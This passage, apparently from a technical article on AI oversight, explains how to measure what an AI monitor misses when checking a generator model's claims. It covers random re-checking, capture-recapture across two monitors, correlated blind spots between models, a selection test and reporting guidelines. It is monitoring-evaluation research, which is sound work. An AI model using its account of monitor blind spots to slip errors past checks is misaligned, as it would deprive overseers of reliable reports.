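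In the random sample, Gun traced all 16 shared misses to rules the four models had in common. Some limits were outside the selected passages, and others were of a kind the instructions did not ask for. In one case, all four models found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break. A rule that compared quotations with the source rejected all four quotations because they left out the page number in the middle. A stronger model given only the same passages and rules would also have missed most of these limits.

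Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees assume that the second, stronger checker is always right, which matters when errors are rare. If 4 percent of the claims the monitor left unflagged are wrong, and the stronger checker catches them but also flags 2 percent of the sound ones, about a third of its flags will be false. People should therefore confirm each flagged error before it enters the estimate. The guarantees also require a fresh sample for each version of the monitor. A developer who studies the misses and then repairs the monitor cannot use the same claims to show that the repair worked.

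### Comparing two monitors

The third method compares what two monitors find in the same text. Ecologists call it *capture-recapture* because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

Suppose one monitor finds 12 errors and another finds 10, of which 6 are the same. Together they have found 16. The first monitor found 6 of the second one's 10 errors, which suggests that it finds 60 percent of all errors, and 12 ÷ 0.6 is 20. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives

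(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 = 19.4.

So about three errors remain unseen, and the first monitor's error coverage is about 62 percent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) shows that Chapman's formula often gives too low a figure. Its formula for two searchers who each look for everything gives 7 × 5 ÷ 6, or about 6, unseen errors, for a total of 22. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and its standard deviation is about 5.

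The two monitors' finds must be real, and the evaluator must match them correctly. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that in ecology, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which makes the estimate too high. A false alarm has the same effect. If 2 of the first monitor's 12 finds were false alarms that the second did not share, the correct estimate would be 16 errors, not 19. The estimate also rises if the evaluator fails to notice that two alarms concern the same error. With 4 matches instead of 6, it would be 28.

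Shared blind spots push the estimate the other way. Suppose the text contains 30 errors, and neither monitor can recognise 10 of them. Of the other 20, the first monitor finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 6 found by both, as before. The estimate is still 19 errors, so the first monitor appears to catch 62 percent of errors when it actually catches 40 percent.

Milder overlap matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. If two models miss shares *a* and *b* of the false ones, the share that both miss is

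*a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) × √(*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. For the models' written answers, *r* averaged about 0.25. Take 100 errors and two monitors that miss 40 and 50 percent of them. If their misses were independent, both would miss 20 errors. At a correlation of 0.25 both miss 26, and capture-recapture suggests a total of 83 errors instead of 100.

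Choosing the second monitor from another model family helps only a little. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, which used the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. A stronger second monitor may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

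A second source helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, where the true total was known. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, after another 23 runs were excluded for technical faults. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, raised this to 269. Nothing in the failed estimates showed that they were wrong. A monitor that searches the web might be paired with a program that recalculates figures or a specialist who reads the report unaided.

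| Method | Best use | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Finding the step at which the monitor loses errors | Coverage looks too high if planted errors are easier |
| Random re-checking | Estimating error coverage on real reports | Repeats the monitor's misses if the stronger checker shares its inputs |
| Two monitors | Estimating a minimum number of errors | Total too low with shared blind spots, too high with false alarms |

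The main figure should come from random re-checking, because it is the only one of the three methods that directly measures the generator's own missed errors.

### A test of how the monitor chooses

None of these methods shows whether the monitor chooses its claims well. For that, an evaluator has to compare its choices with other choices from the same reports:

1. Have the generator write about 200 reports of the kind it will write in use. The monitor makes its choices live but does not interrupt, so every selection rule faces the same text.
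2. Build one list of claims for each report from the full text. For each claim, log its position, the monitor's score, whether the monitor selected it, and how many checks remained.
3. Have people or a much stronger checker establish whether each claim is supported and how much harm an error would do. They should not know which claims the monitor selected.
4. Afterwards, run the monitor's search and verdict on every claim, including those it did not select. The evaluator can then work out what any selection rule would have caught.
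5. Compare the rules with the same number of checks per report.

Random selection is the lower benchmark, and the upper one is an ideal rule that selects claims using full information about which are wrong and which of those errors a check would expose. If the monitor selects 40 percent of the errors, random selection finds 12.5 percent and the ideal rule finds all of them, the monitor has achieved (40 − 12.5) ÷ (100 − 12.5), or 31 percent, of the possible improvement over random selection. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with errors weighted by harm.

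Comparing the monitor with other selection rules would show where its advantage comes from. If checking the five claims with the most doubtful wording works equally well, the monitor's judgement adds nothing. Having a stronger model choose the claims, while the weak monitor still checks them, would show how much the monitor's weakness worsens the selection. The log would also show which kinds of claims a weak monitor chooses more often, such as numbers over causes or early claims over late ones.

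At two errors per report, 200 reports contain about 400 errors. If the errors are independent, that sample gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting that a monitor does better than chance when it selects 17.5 percent of errors instead of the expected 12.5 percent. The largest task is labelling the 8,000 claims. To reduce it, the evaluator can label every claim that any of the rules selects and a random sample of the rest, giving the sampled claims more weight. A second experiment, in which the monitor interrupts the writer, would show whether its alarms improve the finished reports.

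### What to report

The usual summary, the share of alarms that are correct, leaves out the misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of AI labels on job advertisements, found that about 95 percent of the jobs labelled as remote really were remote. It argues that an audit must also establish how many remote jobs the labels missed, and which ones. For a monitor, a useful report of results would contain:

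- the generator and monitor, the kind of text, and whether anyone trained or selected the generator using the monitor's verdicts;
- the method of splitting text into claims, the average number of claims per report and the share that are unsupported;
- the number of checks per report, with their time and cost;
- claim coverage, error coverage and the share of harm prevented, with intervals, and the share of errors surviving each step;
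- the false-alarm rate per claim and per report;
- the source of the errors, the method of estimating misses, and who decided which claims were true;
- the result of random selection with the same number of checks;
- the kinds of error that the monitor missed nearly every time;
- the predictive value of a pass, with the report length and starting odds behind it.

The unit of measurement needs care. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

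In the re-checking example of 100 reports, the monitor caught an estimated 20 percent of unsupported claims with 5 checks per 40-claim report (95 percent interval, 13 to 33 percent). Random selection with the same checker would have caught about 6 percent.
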